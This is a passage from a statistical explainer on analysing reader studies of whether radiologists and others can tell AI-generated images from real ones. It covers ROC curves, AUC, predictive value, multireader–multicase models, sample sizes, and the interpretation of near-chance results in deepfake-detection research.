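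Pooling can lower d′ even when everyone has the same skill. Wixted's two people each have a d′ of about 2.0, but averaging their rates gives 91% for old faces and 33% for new ones, which yields a d′ of 1.78. The pooled value is lower because the ROC curve bends, so a point halfway between two points on the curve lies below it. If readers differ in skill, pooling can instead raise d′. For example, if all four chest radiologists had the same false-alarm rate of 7.6%, their separate d′ values for the hardest fakes would average about 0.80, compared with the pooled 0.91.

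*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) shows that the way a study combines its readers' results can affect its conclusions. It reanalyzes a well-known comparison between a skin-cancer program and 22 dermatologists. The original study averaged the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity separately, and the resulting "average dermatologist" did worse than the program. Only four of the 22 did worse than this average. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer instead fitted a summary ROC curve, a method that medical researchers use to combine studies of a diagnostic test. It treats each reader as one point and fits a single curve to all the points. The dermatologists' AUC was 0.97, against 0.94 for the program. The reanalysis is approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated the dermatologists' results by eye from a published graph.

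A summary curve would suit the many real-or-fake tests that collect only yes-or-no answers. It needs only four counts from each reader: fakes caught, fakes missed, real items accepted and real items rejected. The curve would still be very uncertain with four readers, but others can calculate it if a paper publishes these counts.

### Pairing the fakes that readers had missed

After the main test, Wang and colleagues again showed each radiologist the image-conditioned fakes that the radiologist had mistaken for real. They paired each fake with the real X-ray of the patient whose age, sex and findings were used in the prompt, and asked which of the two was AI-generated. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1% of pairs with a GPT fake (707 of 894) and 84.4% of pairs with a Gemini fake (672 of 796).

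| Radiologist's experience | GPT fakes caught at first | Missed GPT fakes picked from a pair | Gemini fakes caught at first | Missed Gemini fakes picked from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 41% | 98% | 46% | 97% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% | 31% | 91% |
| 13 years | 46% | 72% | 56% | 69% |
| 4 years | 5% | 61% | 19% | 78% |

These percentages don't estimate the AUC. The AUC is the expected forced-choice score when the fakes are a random sample, but these fakes were all ones that had already deceived the reader, which should make the pairs harder than average. If the radiologists had simply compared their first impressions of the two images, they would have scored roughly 64% for GPT and 67% for Gemini under the equal-variance model.

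They did much better than that, probably for several reasons. They had the usual advantages of a paired test, they were seeing both images for the second time, and the real X-ray showed the same disease in the same patient that the fake was supposed to depict. The study can't separate these effects, and it didn't test how readers did when they saw the missed fakes again without the real X-rays.

The radiologist with 16 years of experience caught under a third of the image-conditioned fakes at first but picked out more than nine in ten of the rest in the pairs. This reader may have noticed something odd the first time but not thought it was enough to call the image fake. The radiologist with 13 years of experience caught the most fakes at first and then did less well on the pairs. The fakes this reader had missed were probably harder, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean less skill.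 Each reader had a different set of pairs, so the scores can't be used to rank the four radiologists.

The results show that most of the missed fakes contained visible clues, but a radiologist might not find those clues at work, where, as Wang and colleagues note, there is usually no matching real image for comparison. An earlier film of the same patient might partly substitute for one.

### Drawing the curve from ratings

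If readers rate their suspicion, the experimenter can draw each reader's ROC curve from several points instead of inferring it from one. For the invented reader who rated 40 fakes and 60 real items from 1 to 6, the six possible ratings give five cutoffs, each of which gives one point on the curve.

| Scores that count as "fake" | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Percent correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
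| 6 | 16/40 (40%) | 3/60 (5%) | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5–6 | 24/40 (60%) | 7/60 (12%) | 77% | 1.4 |
| 4–6 | 30/40 (75%) | 12/60 (20%) | 78% | 1.5 |
| 3–6 | 34/40 (85%) | 19/60 (32%) | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2–6 | 36/40 (90%) | 27/60 (45%) | 69% | 1.4 |

Percent correct ranges from 69% to 78% even though the reader's scores haven't changed, while d′ stays almost the same. Joining the points and the two corners with straight lines gives the empirical ROC curve. The area under the curve (AUC) can also be calculated directly from the 2,400 possible pairs of one fake and one real item. The fake has the higher score in 1,854 pairs and the same score in 286. Counting each tie as half gives 1,997 out of 2,400, an AUC of 0.83.

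Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate the area, because they cut across the bends of the true curve. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve that assumes normal distributions but lets suspicion vary more in one group than in the other. To do this, one converts all the rates with z, fits a straight line through the points and calculates:

AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

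The slope is the standard deviation of suspicion for real items divided by the standard deviation for fakes, so a slope near 1 supports the equal-variance assumption. For the invented reader, the slope is about 1.03 and the smooth AUC is about 0.85.

Ratings from real readers may be less regular. *MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025) describes software for such studies, using data from five radiologists who rated MRI scans of 114 patients for a tear in the aorta. Each radiologist rated two types of scan, giving ten curves. Nine had slopes between 0.20 and 0.64, so suspicion varied much more among patients with a tear than among those without. In the tenth, the radiologist separated the patients so well that the software couldn't fit a normal smooth curve and recommended the empirical one.

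Suspicion might also vary more among fakes than among real images, especially when the fakes come from several generators. If it varied twice as much among the fakes in the chest X-ray study, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give an AUC of about 0.70, not 0.82. Joining the study's single ROC point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives 0.69, the same as its balanced accuracy. For the hardest fakes, the straight-line area is 0.61, compared with 0.74 from the equal-variance formula. The radiologists did better than guessing by any of these calculations, but the AUC depends on an assumption that the study couldn't check.

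Ratings also have problems. In *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found that readers' confidence scores in data from a study of bowel scans were far from normally distributed. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that radiologists normally report a nodule as present or absent, so asking them to score it on a long scale may produce behavior seen only in the laboratory. The same objection applies to rating how fake an X-ray looks, which is at least as unfamiliar a task.

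An AUC can also fall below 0.5, which means the reader tends to find real items more suspicious than fakes. Stanislaw and Todorov say this can happen by chance or because readers mix up the responses. Chance is enough to explain the result for the first neuroradiologist in the pituitary study, whose d′ of −0.10 corresponds to an AUC of 0.47. Experimenters who get a much lower AUC, such as 0.2, should first check whether they reversed the labels in the analysis.

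If a reader's AUC is below 0.5 and the labels are right, the reader may be noticing a real difference but misinterpreting it, for example by assuming that blurred or badly positioned X-rays are fake when the generator produces only clean ones. An AUC of 0.3 then contains as much information as one of 0.7, and telling the reader which features indicate a fake might raise their AUC from 0.3 to 0.7. Averaging a reader at 0.3 with one at 0.7 gives 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that neither could see any difference.

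### What an alarm is worth when fakes are rare

Someone who has just heard a radiologist call an X-ray fake wants to know how likely the radiologist is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of "fake" answers that are correct:

Predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies the chest radiologists' overall rates to 100,000 images.

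| Share of fakes | Fakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 45 | 7,571 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 450 | 7,502 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 4,504 | 6,820 | 40% |
| 1 in 2 | 22,520 | 3,789 | 86% |
| 4 in 5, as in the study | 36,031 | 1,516 | 96% |

In the study, a radiologist who called an image synthetic was nearly always right. But if one image in 1,000 were fake, the same radiologists would raise about 168 false alarms for every fake they caught. Wang and colleagues caution that the predictive value would probably be lower where fakes are rare. The table's figures also hold only if the radiologists' rates stay the same, and radiologists may change their criterion for calling an image synthetic when they see fewer fakes.

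A quick way to do the calculation is to divide sensitivity by the false-alarm rate, which gives about 6 here. An alarm multiplies the odds that an image is fake by this number, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 168, and even odds become about 6 to 1. An expert witness's opinion that an X-ray is fake may therefore be useful evidence when the other side already has good reason to doubt the X-ray, but the same opinion about a random film from the archive would almost certainly be wrong.

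A "real" answer is less informative. It multiplies the odds that an image is fake by about 0.6. If one image in 100 is fake, about one in 167 of the images these radiologists accept as real will be fake.

Stricter readers would raise fewer false alarms, but they would also catch fewer fakes. Suppose one image in 100 at a hospital is fake, and the hospital wants half of all alarms to be right. Under the equal-variance model, readers with a d′ of 1.31 could meet that target only by being so strict that they caught about one fake in 200. This figure depends on the far ends of the normal curve, where the model is least reliable, but it shows how little a stricter criterion can help when fakes are rare.

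A low predictive value matters less when checking an alarm is easy and does no harm. If an insurer can ask the hospital for the original file whenever a reader is suspicious, readers with these rates would find 45% of the fakes while querying about 8% of the claims. But if an alarm means accusing the claimant of fraud, and one claim in 1,000 is fake, nearly all the accusations would be false.

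## Allowing for differences between readers and between items

Two radiologists can score so differently on the same test that their average describes neither of them. In *MAGAN*, Liu, Meng and Zhong (2021) trained a generative adversarial network to add tumors to CT images of the liver. Two experienced radiologists from a Chinese hospital then tried to tell 50 real images from 50 synthetic ones.

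| | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 1.00 |
| Radiologist 2 | 6 of 50 (12%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | −0.18 |

Radiologist 1 could often tell the synthetic tumors from real ones, and explained that the synthetic ones looked slightly too dark. Radiologist 2 showed no sign of being able to tell them apart. The paper concludes that the synthetic images were almost identical to real ones, which fits only radiologist 2's results.

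Two readers are too few to show how well radiologists in general would do. Their balanced accuracies were 69% and 48%, an average of 58.5%. Based on these two scores, the 95% confidence interval for the average of all similar radiologists (the range of values that a test at the usual 5% level would not reject) runs from −75% to 192%, which includes every possible accuracy from 0% to 100%.

### Answers that share a reader or an item

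Pooling the 200 answers would make it look as if radiologists as a group could detect these fakes, although all the evidence of detection comes from radiologist 1. Together the two radiologists called 38 of 100 fakes fake, and also called 21 of 100 real images fake. A chi-squared test, which assumes that every answer is independent of the others, gives p = 0.008. Showing the same two people another thousand images would probably make the p-value much smaller, but we would still know nothing about a third radiologist.

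Large tests have the same problem. In the chest X-ray study by Wang and colleagues, four radiologists gave 1,280 answers about the hardest fakes and caught 30.2% of them. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be 28% to 33%. But the radiologists' individual detection rates were 41%, 30%, 46% and 5%. If we treat the four as a sample from a larger group of radiologists, the 95% interval for the group's average is about 1% to 60%. The narrow interval describes, at best, how these four people would do on more fakes of the same kind.

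Readers also judge the same items, so their answers aren't independent. Suppose one fake in a test happens to show a rib that ends in mid-air, and all eight readers catch it. Their eight correct answers all depend on that fake being in the test, and with a different sample of fakes, all eight scores might have been lower. Adding readers doesn't reduce this kind of luck, because the new readers see the same fakes.

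Researchers commit what psychologists call the "stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy" when they generalize to other items without allowing for chance in which items were selected. Language researchers often try to avoid this by running one analysis across participants and another across items, but according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, this fails to keep false positives at the intended rate. The opposite mistake is to allow for chance in the selection of items but not of readers. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer criticize a method for combining readers' results because it estimated uncertainty by resampling only the cases, which made the AUC look more precise than it was.

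### Fixed and random readers and items

In an analysis, readers are "random" if they are treated as a sample from a larger group, and "fixed" if the conclusions apply only to the readers in the study. Items can also be random or fixed.

The choice can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. In the study of aortic tears that supplied the ROC curves with unequal slopes, the five radiologists' average AUCs were 0.897 with one type of MRI scan and 0.941 with the other. The p-values in the table are from tests of whether the two types differ. The first is from *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018), and the other two are from the software guide by Smith and Hillis.

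| Readers | Patients | p | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.052 | Similar radiologists reading scans of similar patients |
| Fixed | Random | 0.019 | These five radiologists reading scans of similar patients |
| Random | Fixed | 0.042 | Similar radiologists reading scans of these 114 patients |

All three analyses are legitimate, and the choice depends on whether the researchers want to generalize to other readers, other items, or both. A claim that "radiologists can (or can't) recognize AI-generated X-rays" requires treating both readers and items as random. Fixed readers would suit an insurer that wants to know how well its own three medical reviewers detect fakes. Fixed items might suit a comparison of residents with specialists on one set of images, if the researchers care more about generalizing to other doctors than to other images.

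Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. If there are fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed. The liver study could then report that radiologist 1 could tell this network's fakes from real images, and that there was no evidence that radiologist 2 could. Hillis and Schartz also want authors to state which populations their conclusions cover, and complain that too often they don't.

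An analysis can treat readers as random even if they weren't randomly sampled. If all eight readers work at the same teaching hospital, the calculation will still produce an interval for "similar readers", and somebody has to judge which other readers are similar. Likewise, treating fakes from one generator as random accounts for variation among that generator's images, but not for differences between generators.

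### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

Statisticians have standard ways of handling two random factors at once, but these need an outcome for each reader and item. Hillis, a statistician at the University of Iowa, points out that a measure such as the AUC has no value for a single item, because it summarizes all of a reader's answers. He describes the method that Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published in 1995 as the standard approach to this problem. Their model for the AUC of reader j using test i is:

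AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the test (such as the type of scan), and Rⱼ is how much better or worse than average the reader is. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ accounts for a reader doing particularly well or badly with one test. The error εᵢⱼ includes variation from which items happened to be in the study and from the reader's inconsistency.

Unlike in an ordinary analysis of variance, the errors in this model are correlated, because the readers judged the same items. Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors on two tests, Cov2 is the covariance between two readers' errors on the same test, and Cov3 is the covariance between two readers' errors on different tests.

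A real-or-fake test usually has one task and nothing to compare it with, so the model shrinks to:

AUCⱼ = μ + Rⱼ + εⱼ

The aim is to estimate μ, the average AUC of all similar readers on all similar items, and to see how far it is from 0.5. The estimate is the plain average of the readers' AUCs. Its standard error and degrees of freedom are:

SE = √[(MS(R) + r·Cov2)/r]

df = (MS(R) + r·Cov2)² / [MS(R)²/(r − 1)]

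MS(R) is the variance of the readers' AUCs, r is the number of readers, and Cov2 is the covariance between different readers' AUCs that comes from judging the same items. If the estimate of Cov2 is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. The 95% interval extends on each side of the average by the standard error times a multiplier from the t distribution, which is about 2 when there are many degrees of freedom and larger when there are few.

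The formula adds Cov2 because the spread between readers doesn't include error they all share. An easy set of fakes, for example, raises everyone's AUC together. If σ²_R is the variance of the readers' true skill and Var is the variance of one reader's error, the average of r readers has a variance of [σ²_R + Var + (r − 1)·Cov2]/r. But the expected value of MS(R) is only σ²_R + Var − Cov2, so MS(R)/r is on average too small by exactly Cov2.

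The software usually estimates Cov2 with the jackknife. It removes one item, recalculates every reader's AUC, puts the item back and does the same with the next. Cov2 is large if removing an item tends to lower or raise all the readers' AUCs together. For each pair of readers, the software calculates how far each reader's recalculated AUC is from the average of that reader's recalculated AUCs. It multiplies the two readers' deviations for each item, adds up the products over all N items and multiplies the sum by (N − 1)/N. It then averages the results over all pairs of readers. This requires each reader's answer to each item, so nobody can calculate Cov2 for the liver study from the published percentages.

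Smith and Hillis's guide to their free software, MRMCaov, includes an analysis of one type of MRI scan by itself, which can be used to check the formulas. For the five radiologists, MS(R) is 0.002742 and Cov2 is 0.000461, so MS(R) + 5 × Cov2 is 0.005048. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0318, and the formula for degrees of freedom gives 13.6. Both match the guide's output. The average AUC was 0.911, with an interval of 0.843 to 0.979.

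The original 1995 method for comparing tests used too few degrees of freedom. *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, part of an online textbook, recounts its author's simulation of 2,000 studies of two equally good tests. A valid method should have found a false difference in about 100 of them, but the 1995 method found none. Hillis suggested a different formula for the degrees of freedom, which brought the false positive rate in the simulations to 5%. The single-test formula above follows the same approach. It treats Cov2 as known exactly, so it is probably a little optimistic when there are few items.

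### Eight readers whose average is 0.55

Suppose eight radiologists rate the same 50 fake and 50 real X-rays, and their AUCs are 0.52, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47, 0.63, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.54. The average is 0.55. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.0208, and dividing by 7 gives an MS(R) of 0.00297. Suppose also that the jackknife gives a Cov2 of 0.0010.

| | Readers and items random | Readers random, items fixed |
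|---|---|---|
| Standard error | √[(0.00297 + 8 × 0.0010)/8] = 0.037 | √(0.00297/8) = 0.019 |
| Degrees of freedom | 95 | 7 |
| 95% interval | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| p for a difference from 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The interval in the right-hand column starts at 0.504, so it just excludes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. It comes from an ordinary t-test on the eight AUCs, which many researchers would run without considering differences between items. The test supports the claim that radiologists like these would do better than guessing on these 100 X-rays. But if three or four of the fakes happened to have obvious flaws, those alone could explain the result. Once the analysis allows for chance in which X-rays were selected, the interval includes 0.5, and there is no longer good evidence that radiologists could detect other fakes from the same source.

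The wider interval also includes 0.62, so the radiologists may still be able to detect the fakes. To conclude that radiologists can't, the researchers would need the whole interval to lie within a margin around 0.5 that they had chosen in advance.

Cov2 is small compared with MS(R), but it accounts for 73% of the variance of the average because averaging over eight readers divides MS(R) by eight and leaves Cov2 unchanged.

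Results from real data can change almost as much. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, from an online textbook on reader studies, compares nine radiologists with a computer program at finding tumors in 200 mammograms. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the radiologists located 71% of the tumors on average and the program 59%. When the analysis treated the cases as fixed, p was 0.00015 and the 95% interval for the difference was 8 to 16 percentage points. Allowing for variation between cases raised p to 0.04 and widened the interval to 0.4 to 23 points.

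The chapter's method would also work for comparing human readers with software that detects fakes. The analyst subtracts the software's AUC from each reader's AUC on the same items, because the software's AUC would also change with a different set of items and so shouldn't be treated as a fixed target. The analyst then applies the single-test formulas to the differences, with zero in place of 0.5, and calculates Cov2 from the differences too.

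### Other methods and software

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz's 1992 method first computes a pseudovalue for each reader on each item. With 100 items, the pseudovalue is 100 times the reader's AUC minus 99 times the reader's AUC without that item. If a reader's AUC is 0.550 with all the items and 0.545 without a certain fake, the pseudovalue for that fake is 1.045, which is well above 0.550 because including the fake raised the reader's AUC. The method then runs an ordinary analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, with readers and items as random factors.

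Pseudovalues are not independent observations, and *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* accepts Hillis's criticism that the method works but lacks a firm statistical basis. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (2005) found that the two methods give the same answer when every reader judges every item and both methods use the jackknife and calculate the AUC in the same way. Hillis and Schartz treat the older method as a special case of Obuchowski and Rockette's, which also covers more complicated designs.

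Gallas, the FDA scientist, uses a method based on U-statistics, which are averages over all possible combinations of readers and items. It divides the variance of the average AUC into seven parts without assuming a model for the scores:

Variance = α₁/N₀ + α₂/N₁ + α₃/(N₀N₁) + α₄/r + α₅/(N₀r) + α₆/(N₁r) + α₇/(N₀N₁r)

In a real-or-fake test, N₀ would be the number of real items and N₁ the number of fakes. The first three parts come from the real items, the fakes and how the two happen to pair up. The fourth comes from the readers, and the last three arise because readers differ in which items they find difficult.

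This approach shows which kind of item a study needs more of. Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012), in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, applied it to a breast-cancer study. When radiologists read without computer assistance, α₁ (cases without cancer) was 0.005 and α₂ (cases with cancer) was 0.038, so with equal numbers of each, the cancer cases contributed about seven times as much variance. Likewise, if the fakes in a real-or-fake test vary more than the real images, the experimenter should add fakes.

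Gallas's free program, iMRMC, does these calculations. Gallas writes in *Package 'iMRMC'* that the program can handle any study design, including those with missing answers. MRMCaov can also handle missing answers, provided the analyst uses the jackknife or its "unbiased" option.

The choice between these methods seldom matters much. In simulations, Obuchowski and colleagues found that Gallas's method and two methods related to Obuchowski and Rockette's had nearly the same power. In the breast-cancer study, the three methods gave p-values from 0.064 to 0.079. How the AUC is calculated can matter more. Smith and Hillis report that p in the MRI study was 0.05 with empirical ROC curves and 0.13 with smooth ones. The analyst should therefore choose the type of curve before seeing the results.

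If readers only answer "real" or "fake", an analyst can still use any of these methods by treating the answers as a two-point rating scale. The empirical AUC then equals balanced accuracy. The analyst can also use the same methods to analyze sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately.

A mixed-effects logistic model works directly with the yes-or-no answers. A suitable version is:

log-odds of answering "fake" = a + b·F + u(reader) + v(reader)·F + w(item)

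F is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real item. b measures how much more readily an average reader says "fake" when the item is fake than when it is real, so it serves much the same purpose as d′. Readers differ in how readily they call anything fake (u) and in how well they tell fakes from real items (v). Some items look more suspicious than others to everybody (w). *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that classical analysis of variance could handle only one random factor, usually the participants, whereas mixed models can include both participants and items.

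This kind of model is useful for explaining detection because the analyst can add terms for the generator, the diagnosis or the reader's specialty. Wang and colleagues' odds ratios came from a model of this general type. However, b is measured in log-odds, which are harder to interpret than an AUC. The model also needs enough readers to estimate how much they differ. *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification* reports a language experiment with 64 participants, but the researchers still had to settle for the fullest model their software could fit. With four radiologists, the software may fail to estimate v or may set its variance to zero.

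Leaving v out is a serious mistake if the aim is to generalize to other readers, because the model then treats all readers as equally skilled. In the liver study, this would ignore the main finding. A reader's tendency to say "fake", u, can't replace v because it can't explain why radiologist 1 caught so many more fakes without a similar rise in false alarms.

A study can use both kinds of analysis. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected a score and a yes-or-no decision for every case. It analyzed the AUC with Obuchowski and Rockette's method, and sensitivity and specificity with mixed models.

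### How many readers and items

The variance of the average AUC can be written in a form that shows what more readers and more items would achieve:

Variance = [σ²_R + (Var − Cov2)]/r + Cov2

Adding readers shrinks only the part in brackets. Adding items shrinks Var and Cov2, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items, but does not change σ²_R, the real differences in skill between readers.

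To plan a study, the experimenter needs estimates of all three quantities. Hillis and Schartz recommend getting them from a pilot or a similar earlier study. If there isn't one, they give an approximate formula by Obuchowski for Var:

Var ≈ (0.0099/N₁) × e^(−a²/2) × [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8)/k]

Here a is √2 times z(AUC), N₁ is the number of fakes and k is the number of real items per fake. For an AUC of 0.55 with 50 fakes and 50 real items, Var is about 0.0032. In the eight-reader example, σ²_R would then be about 0.0008, so the readers' true AUCs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, and most of the spread from 0.47 to 0.63 would be due to chance.

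With these values, the 95% interval would extend about this far on either side of the average:

| Items | 4 readers | 8 readers | 16 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fake, 50 real | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.068 |
| 100 fake, 100 real | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 200 fake, 200 real | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.036 |

Four readers with 200 items would give about the same precision as 16 readers with 100 items, with half as many readings. Even with unlimited readers, the margin would not fall below about 0.06 in a test with 50 fakes and 50 real items. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true average of 0.60 is better than guessing, a study would need roughly eight readers and 55 items of each kind. For a true average of 0.55, it would need about 16 readers and 210 items of each kind.

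These numbers hold only if the readers have similar skill. If their true AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, the margin with four readers would be at least 0.16, however many items they judged. The liver and chest X-ray studies both suggest that radiologists can differ widely, at least in how many fakes they catch. Wang and colleagues had 1,600 images, so they would have gained much more from extra radiologists than from extra images.

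A wide spread in skill also makes the average less informative. An average AUC of 0.60 could mean that everyone is slightly better than guessing, or that one reader in five is excellent and the rest are guessing. In the second case, an insurer could make good use of the excellent readers. The model assumes that skill follows a normal distribution, which fits that case badly, so studies should report each reader's AUC as well as the average.

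Comparing two conditions usually requires a different calculation, because the same readers and items may appear in both. Hillis and Schartz wrote a free program for it. Using the MRI study as a pilot, they calculated that a new study would need 213 patients with five readers, 170 with six or 134 with eight to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. If the analysis treated the five readers as fixed, 126 patients would be enough, but the conclusion would apply only to those five. For mixed models, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes a website that calculates power from the shares of the variation due to participants and to items.

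Some comparisons need separate groups of readers, such as radiologists and non-experts. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* used separate groups for diagnosis, with four readers for each type of scan. This design is less efficient than having the same readers judge both types, because differences between the groups add to the uncertainty. In Hillis and Schartz's example, it took two groups of ten readers to match the power of eight readers who judged both types, with nearly the same number of patients.

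### Dividing the readers into groups

In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every item. In a split-plot study, the experimenter divides the readers and items at random into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own items. A split-plot study covers more items for the same amount of work by the readers. The table uses the values from the eight-reader example, with equal numbers of fake and real items in each set.

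| Design for eight readers | Different items | Total readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges the same 100 items | 100 | 800 | 0.037 |
| Two groups of four, with 100 items each | 200 | 800 | 0.030 |
| Everyone judges the same 200 items | 200 | 1,600 | 0.027 |
| Every reader has a separate 100 items | 800 | 800 | 0.022 |

Splitting the readers into two groups that judge different items gives most of the benefit of doubling the items without any extra readings, because a fourth reading of one X-ray adds less information than a first reading of another. Obuchowski and colleagues made a similar comparison for studies of two types of scan, with 720 readings in each design. The variance was about 1.6 times as high when six readers all judged the same 60 patients as when 12 readers in four groups covered 120 patients between them. Each of the 12 readers also had half as many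 readings to do.

Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) point out in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that this precision requires more patients whose true diagnosis is known. In cancer research, that can mean waiting for biopsies or years of follow-up. Extra items are much easier to get for a real-or-fake test, because a generator can produce hundreds of fakes in a day and a hospital's archive can supply the real ones. Split-plot designs therefore suit these tests particularly well, although few seem to use them. They also make it easy to keep a real X-ray separate from the fake modeled on it.

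When each reader judges a separate set of items, chance differences in item difficulty no longer affect all the readers' AUCs together, so Cov2 is zero and the ordinary t-test on the AUCs is correct. But you then can't tell whether a reader with a low AUC is poor at the task or had a difficult set. Gallas's rules of thumb are that at least three readers should judge each case and that each reader should judge at least 20 cases of each class, here 20 fakes and 20 real items. Eight readers could therefore be split into two groups of four, but groups of two would be too small.

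## Testing the claim that experts cannot tell

The eight radiologists in the example had an average AUC of 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.62. This is not significantly above chance, but it doesn't show that the radiologists were guessing, as many papers would conclude. A significance test assumes that the readers are guessing and measures how badly the data fit that assumption. Data from a small study rarely fit badly enough to reject it, so the result will probably be "not significant" even if the readers have some skill.

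The mistake is common in radiology. *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies* (May, Guillerman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 194 abstracts from a pediatric radiology conference, 112 of which compared diagnostic techniques. In 36 of the 112, researchers who had found no significant difference claimed without good grounds that the techniques were equivalent or similar. None of the studies was designed to show equivalence, and only one abstract mentioned a small sample as a limitation.

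Real-or-fake tests can lead to the same inference. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) tested embryologists, and then people with a background in AI, on generated pictures of embryos. The second group scored near chance, a result the paper describes as "further confirming the realism of generated images". Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of how well people recognize AI-made content, 17 of which expressed doubt that people could do better than chance. In one of those 17, six athletes and coaches judged half-marathon training plans with 67% accuracy.

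### An average of 55.5% from 56 papers

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence that people are guessing. This meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with an interval from 48.9% to 62.1%. A preprint was titled *As good as chance*, but the published title doesn't include that phrase.

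The interval includes 50%, so the average is not significantly above chance. But it also includes 62%, which would mean a modest ability to tell real items from fake ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, readers with a neutral criterion and 62% accuracy would have an AUC of about 0.67 under the equal-variance model. The results for the separate media are even less certain.

| Type of deepfake | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
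|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |

The abstract describes performance as "consistently at chance level" across all four. For audio, the data are also compatible with people being right five times out of six.

The abstract's second argument is that an odds ratio of 0.64 means people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. Even if people did catch 39% of the fakes, that isn't necessarily worse than guessing. If they also wrongly flagged 28% of the real items, they would be right 55.5% of the time in a test where half the items are fake.

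A later meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy averaged 56.1%, which they report as above chance. This differs from the earlier average by less than one percentage point, so the conclusions most likely differ because studies of a single kind of item gave a more precise average.

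Neither meta-analysis focused on experts, and both averaged very different studies. Stockner and colleagues found that results varied widely between studies. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found the same in their review of 40 studies, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, and noted that the studies were hard to compare because they used different measures. An interval for the average of such studies does not predict how well radiologists can detect X-rays made by a particular generator.

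Counting how many studies reached significance doesn't solve the problem. Only 8 of the 34 estimates in Ramos's review had intervals entirely above 50%, but the review calculated each interval as if every rater had given a single answer. In one of the studies, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Treating their answers as a sample of two gives an interval of roughly 33% to 100%, so even a nearly perfect score counts as inconclusive. These raters were clearly not guessing, though two people are too few to generalize from.

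### Fifty-four correct choices out of a hundred

Li, Jha and colleagues (2026) were more careful with a null result in *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net*. To train software, they made synthetic PET scans of inflamed neck arteries by simulating the physics of the scanner, without generative AI. Five nuclear-medicine physicians each saw 20 pairs of scans, one real and one synthetic, and picked the one they thought was real.

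The physicians chose correctly 54 times out of 100 (p = 0.48), with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. Li and colleagues warned that an accuracy "as high as approximately 0.63 remains within the confidence interval". They interpreted the result as evidence that the scans had no gross flaw, a much weaker claim than that the scans were indistinguishable from real ones. They were less cautious in their discussion section, where they wrote that the physicians "could not reliably discriminate" the scans.

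The warning was justified. With 100 choices, the physicians needed at least 61 correct ones for a significant result. If they could pick the right scan 60% of the time, they would have reached 61 in fewer than half of such studies. The interval also treats the 100 choices as independent. Differences in skill between the physicians may matter little here, because their five scores ranged from 45% to 65%, which is no wider than luck alone would produce among equally skilled physicians. But if all five saw the same 20 pairs, the interval should be wider to account for chance in which pairs were chosen.

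The same percentage can be highly significant in a larger sample. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared two documents and chose the one that seemed human-written. In 54.1% of 1,999 choices, they picked the document whose writer had seen a warning about AI detection over one whose writer had not (p = 0.0002). The study compared two groups of writers, so this result isn't evidence about detecting fakes.

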